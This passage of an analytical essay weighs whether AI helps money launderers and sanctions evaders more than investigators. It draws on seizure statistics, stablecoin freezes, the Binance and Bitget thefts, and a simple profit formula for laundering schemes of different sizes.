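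The paper makes a fair point about privacy law but overstates the contrast when it claims that offensive AI learns from the "entire global ecosystem". Leaks are patchy, and they rarely show which payments a bank secretly reported. A bank has less varied data, but it has its own customers' complete histories. Manual checking is also a weak basis for a forecast, because language models can take it over.

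There is little sign so far that AI has overwhelmed defenders. Arnold quotes a 2025 FATF report on weapons financing that called the evidence on AI "too nascent to draw conclusions". TRM Labs estimated illicit crypto flows at $158 billion in 2025, but Transparency International U.S. notes that TRM also found they had shrunk as a share of all crypto activity. Growth in lawful trading alone can lower that share, so the decline doesn't show that enforcement is keeping up.

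### The argument that defenders gain more

The argument for defenders begins with the permanence of public ledgers. Investigators can re-examine an old theft with a better model, so a launderer has to fool future tracing software as well as today's. But investigators can't always recover the money they find. Blockaid located $287.1 million from its 60 attacks at known addresses where nobody could block it. Public ledgers also don't record payments made through ordinary banks, so their permanence would do little against a network like A7 that uses those banks to pay.

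Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds as well as monitor them. *StableAML* (2026), a study of how to detect stablecoin laundering, cites evidence that freezes have immobilised more than $4 billion in Tether's token and more than $1 billion in Circle's. Together, these totals from several years of freezes equal about 3 percent of TRM's estimate of illicit flows for 2025 alone. Freezes can also come too late. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, found that at least 7.3 percent of the blocked addresses for Tether's token on Ethereum, and 18.7 percent of those for Circle's, were already empty.

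Defenders' power to freeze stolen money also varies widely. After the Binance theft, companies and authorities froze or seized 44 percent of the money. A month earlier, thieves took $387.5 million from another exchange, Bitget. White reports in *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals* that issuers froze only $318,000 of it, less than 0.1 percent, because the thieves had swapped nearly everything into coins that no issuer controls. Even with better AI, defenders would have had no issuer to freeze those coins.

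Pooled data could be a bigger advantage for defenders, because evaders can't easily copy it. Arnold points to Project Aurora, in which the Bank for International Settlements tested joint analysis across institutions and borders and found that it could improve detection. Few countries have laws that allow such pooling, so defenders mostly don't have this advantage yet. Arnold also worries that banks may share less about their detection models for fear that evaders will get hold of them.

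The last premise is that criminals must eventually turn crypto into ordinary money and have few ways to do so. TRM cites this bottleneck as a reason AI adds little to the earlier steps of ransomware laundering. The bottleneck is less of an obstacle for criminals who pay others to convert it for them. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) describes specialised networks that sell laundering as a service, and Corwell reports that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion in illicit crypto in 2025.

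TRM claims that AI has scaled crime and the response to it "in roughly equal measure", and supports this with a table of four changes. The table pairs no-code malware kits with software that lets investigators trace funds in minutes, and deepfakes with deepfake detectors. Most of these tools exist, but because every row has one entry for each side, the table would look balanced even if the entries were very unequal. TRM's index scores only criminals' use of AI, not investigators'. The AMLBench tests also suggest that the claim about fast tracing needs qualifying, since the agent did well on most small thefts but missed almost everything in the largest.

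Banks report gains from AI. According to Corwell, JPMorgan Chase cut its false alarms by 95 percent, and HSBC cut its own by 60 percent while identifying four times as much financial crime. Companies chose to publicise these results, which don't show how much crime the banks still missed. JPMorgan Chase's gain, at least, came from conventional machine learning, which banks could use before language models became widespread.

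### How much money the authorities seize

If AI has helped both sides equally, the share of illicit money that the authorities seize should have stayed about the same. Nobody knows that share precisely enough to test this, but estimates give a rough idea of what it was before AI came into use.

The best-known estimate of how much illicit money governments seize comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. In 2011 it estimated that they seized and froze "much less than one per cent" of illicit financial flows, as UN News (2011) reported. In October 2023 one of the office's section chiefs still put the share of criminal proceeds that governments confiscate at less than 1 percent, according to CND Blog's *CND Thematic Discussions Session 4* (2023), but this may repeat the 2011 estimate. Europol's *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* also cites the UN figure, but as a share of laundered proceeds.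 The UN office put all criminal proceeds at $2.1 trillion in 2009 and the amount available for laundering at $1.6 trillion, so the seized share depends on which total is used, though it is small with any of them.

Europol also estimated that EU countries provisionally seized about €2.4 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, or 2.2 percent of criminal income, and finally confiscated half of that, according to Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*. A later EU report put seizures at 2.2 to 4.4 percent of illicit revenues of €92 billion to €188 billion, according to Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*. Seizures come to about €4.1 billion at either end of that range, so the uncertainty is almost entirely about how much criminals earn.

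Victims of crypto theft do a little better, partly because they know at once that a crime has happened and where the money went first. Global Ledger found that about 7 percent of the money stolen in 2025 came back. In Blockaid's sample, victims had recovered 0.8 percent of the money by early September 2026, and another 7 percent was frozen. Only five of the 60 attacks led to any freezing or recovery. The two samples differ and recoveries take time, so the lower figure for 2026 isn't evidence of a decline.

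Criminals were therefore keeping around 97 or 99 percent of their money long before language models existed, and AI can't raise that share much. It could still make laundering cheaper, so that more people find it worth trying. Defenders have far more room to improve, and even a modest success would multiply what they recover.

### What one scheme earns

A simple formula shows how lower costs and more seizures affect schemes of different sizes:

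gain = V(1 − s)(1 − f) − nA − L

V is the sum to launder, s is the share that the authorities seize, and f is the launderers' percentage fee on what is left. The scheme uses n accounts that cost A each, and L is the cost of labour. The inputs below are invented, except for the higher seizure rate of 44 percent, which matches the Binance case. The fee is 10 percent and each account costs $500 throughout.

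| Scheme | V | n | s | L | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, human labour | $1,000,000 | 50 | 20% | $40,000 | $655,000 |
| Large, cheap AI labour | $1,000,000 | 50 | 20% | $4,000 | $691,000 |
| Large, cheap AI labour, more seizure | $1,000,000 | 50 | 44% | $4,000 | $475,000 |
| Small, human labour | $50,000 | 5 | 20% | $40,000 | −$6,500 |
| Small, cheap AI labour | $50,000 | 5 | 20% | $4,000 | $29,500 |
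| Small, cheap AI labour, more seizure | $50,000 | 5 | 44% | $4,000 | $18,700 |

Cheaper labour saves $36,000 in either scheme. This raises the large scheme's profit by about 5 percent, and the authorities could cancel the gain by seizing 24 percent of the money instead of 20. The same saving turns the small scheme's loss into a profit, and the authorities would have to seize about 86 percent to make it unprofitable again. Raising the seized share from 20 to 44 percent would cost the large scheme $216,000 and the small one $10,800.

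So cheap labour matters most to small schemes, while seizure matters most to large ones. Crypto theft includes both small and large schemes. TRM Labs counted 201 hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, and about 4 percent of them accounted for 75 percent of the losses. Freezing the money from those eight or so hacks would protect most of the value but would not affect the other 190 or so.

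This suggests a more plausible version of Arnold's forecast, in which AI could overwhelm investigators by making thousands of small schemes worthwhile, each too small to justify a week of an investigator's time. Improving large networks like A7 probably wouldn't have that effect.

### Where the formula could mislead

The result for small schemes depends heavily on the assumption that moving $50,000 through five accounts takes as much labour as moving $1 million through fifty. If labour instead costs $800 per account, the large scheme's labour still costs $40,000, but the small scheme's costs only $4,000, and the small scheme earns $29,500 without any AI. Cutting that labour by 90 percent would raise the gain to $33,100, which is a useful saving, but the scheme was already profitable without it. The result therefore holds only if much of the work is the same at any size, such as learning how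 to launder money, which AI can teach, or finding the first reliable contact, where AI helps less.

A small thief can also avoid most of this work by paying a service like AudiA6. Its customers had almost no labour or account costs, so even $50,000 was worth laundering. AI would first reduce such a service's costs, and the thief would benefit only if competition forced the service to lower its fee. If the fee already covers the accounts and the labour, the formula counts those costs twice.

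The price of accounts may not stay at $500 either. If AI made many more schemes worth trying and the supply of usable accounts didn't grow, the schemes' operators would bid up the price. The small scheme could pay up to $6,400 per account before its profit disappeared. Much of the benefit of AI would then go to the people who supply accounts, and a bank that closed mule accounts quickly would hurt small schemes more than the formula suggests. But if generated identities reliably passed the checks, accounts would become cheaper, adding to what small schemes already gain from AI.

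The authorities also cannot set the seized share at a fixed level. Bloomberg Government's *Stablecoin Oversight Poses Challenges as Digital Currency Grows* reports, drawing on Chainalysis, that many laundering networks now expect freezes and move quickly into other assets to avoid them. The Binance rate is therefore a poor guide to the next theft, as Bitget's thieves had already shown a month earlier. Launderers may also charge more when freezes become common. If the fee in the large scheme rose from 10 to 20 percent along with the higher seizure rate, the gain would fall from $475,000 to $419,000, so freezes can hurt criminals even when their own money is not frozen.

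The average share seized also doesn't show how much losses vary between schemes. An average of 20 percent could mean that every scheme loses a fifth of its money or that one scheme in five loses everything. A state that runs hundreds of schemes might not care which, but someone laundering $50,000 once probably would. The formula also leaves out the risk of prison, which the user faces even if an AI agent does the laundering.

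Finally, the formula measures profit, but many sanctions evaders have other goals. A Russian factory that needs a $125,000 machine part may lose far more by standing idle than by paying double. Neither cheaper paperwork nor losing an occasional payment would change its decision much, as long as someone can still deliver the part.
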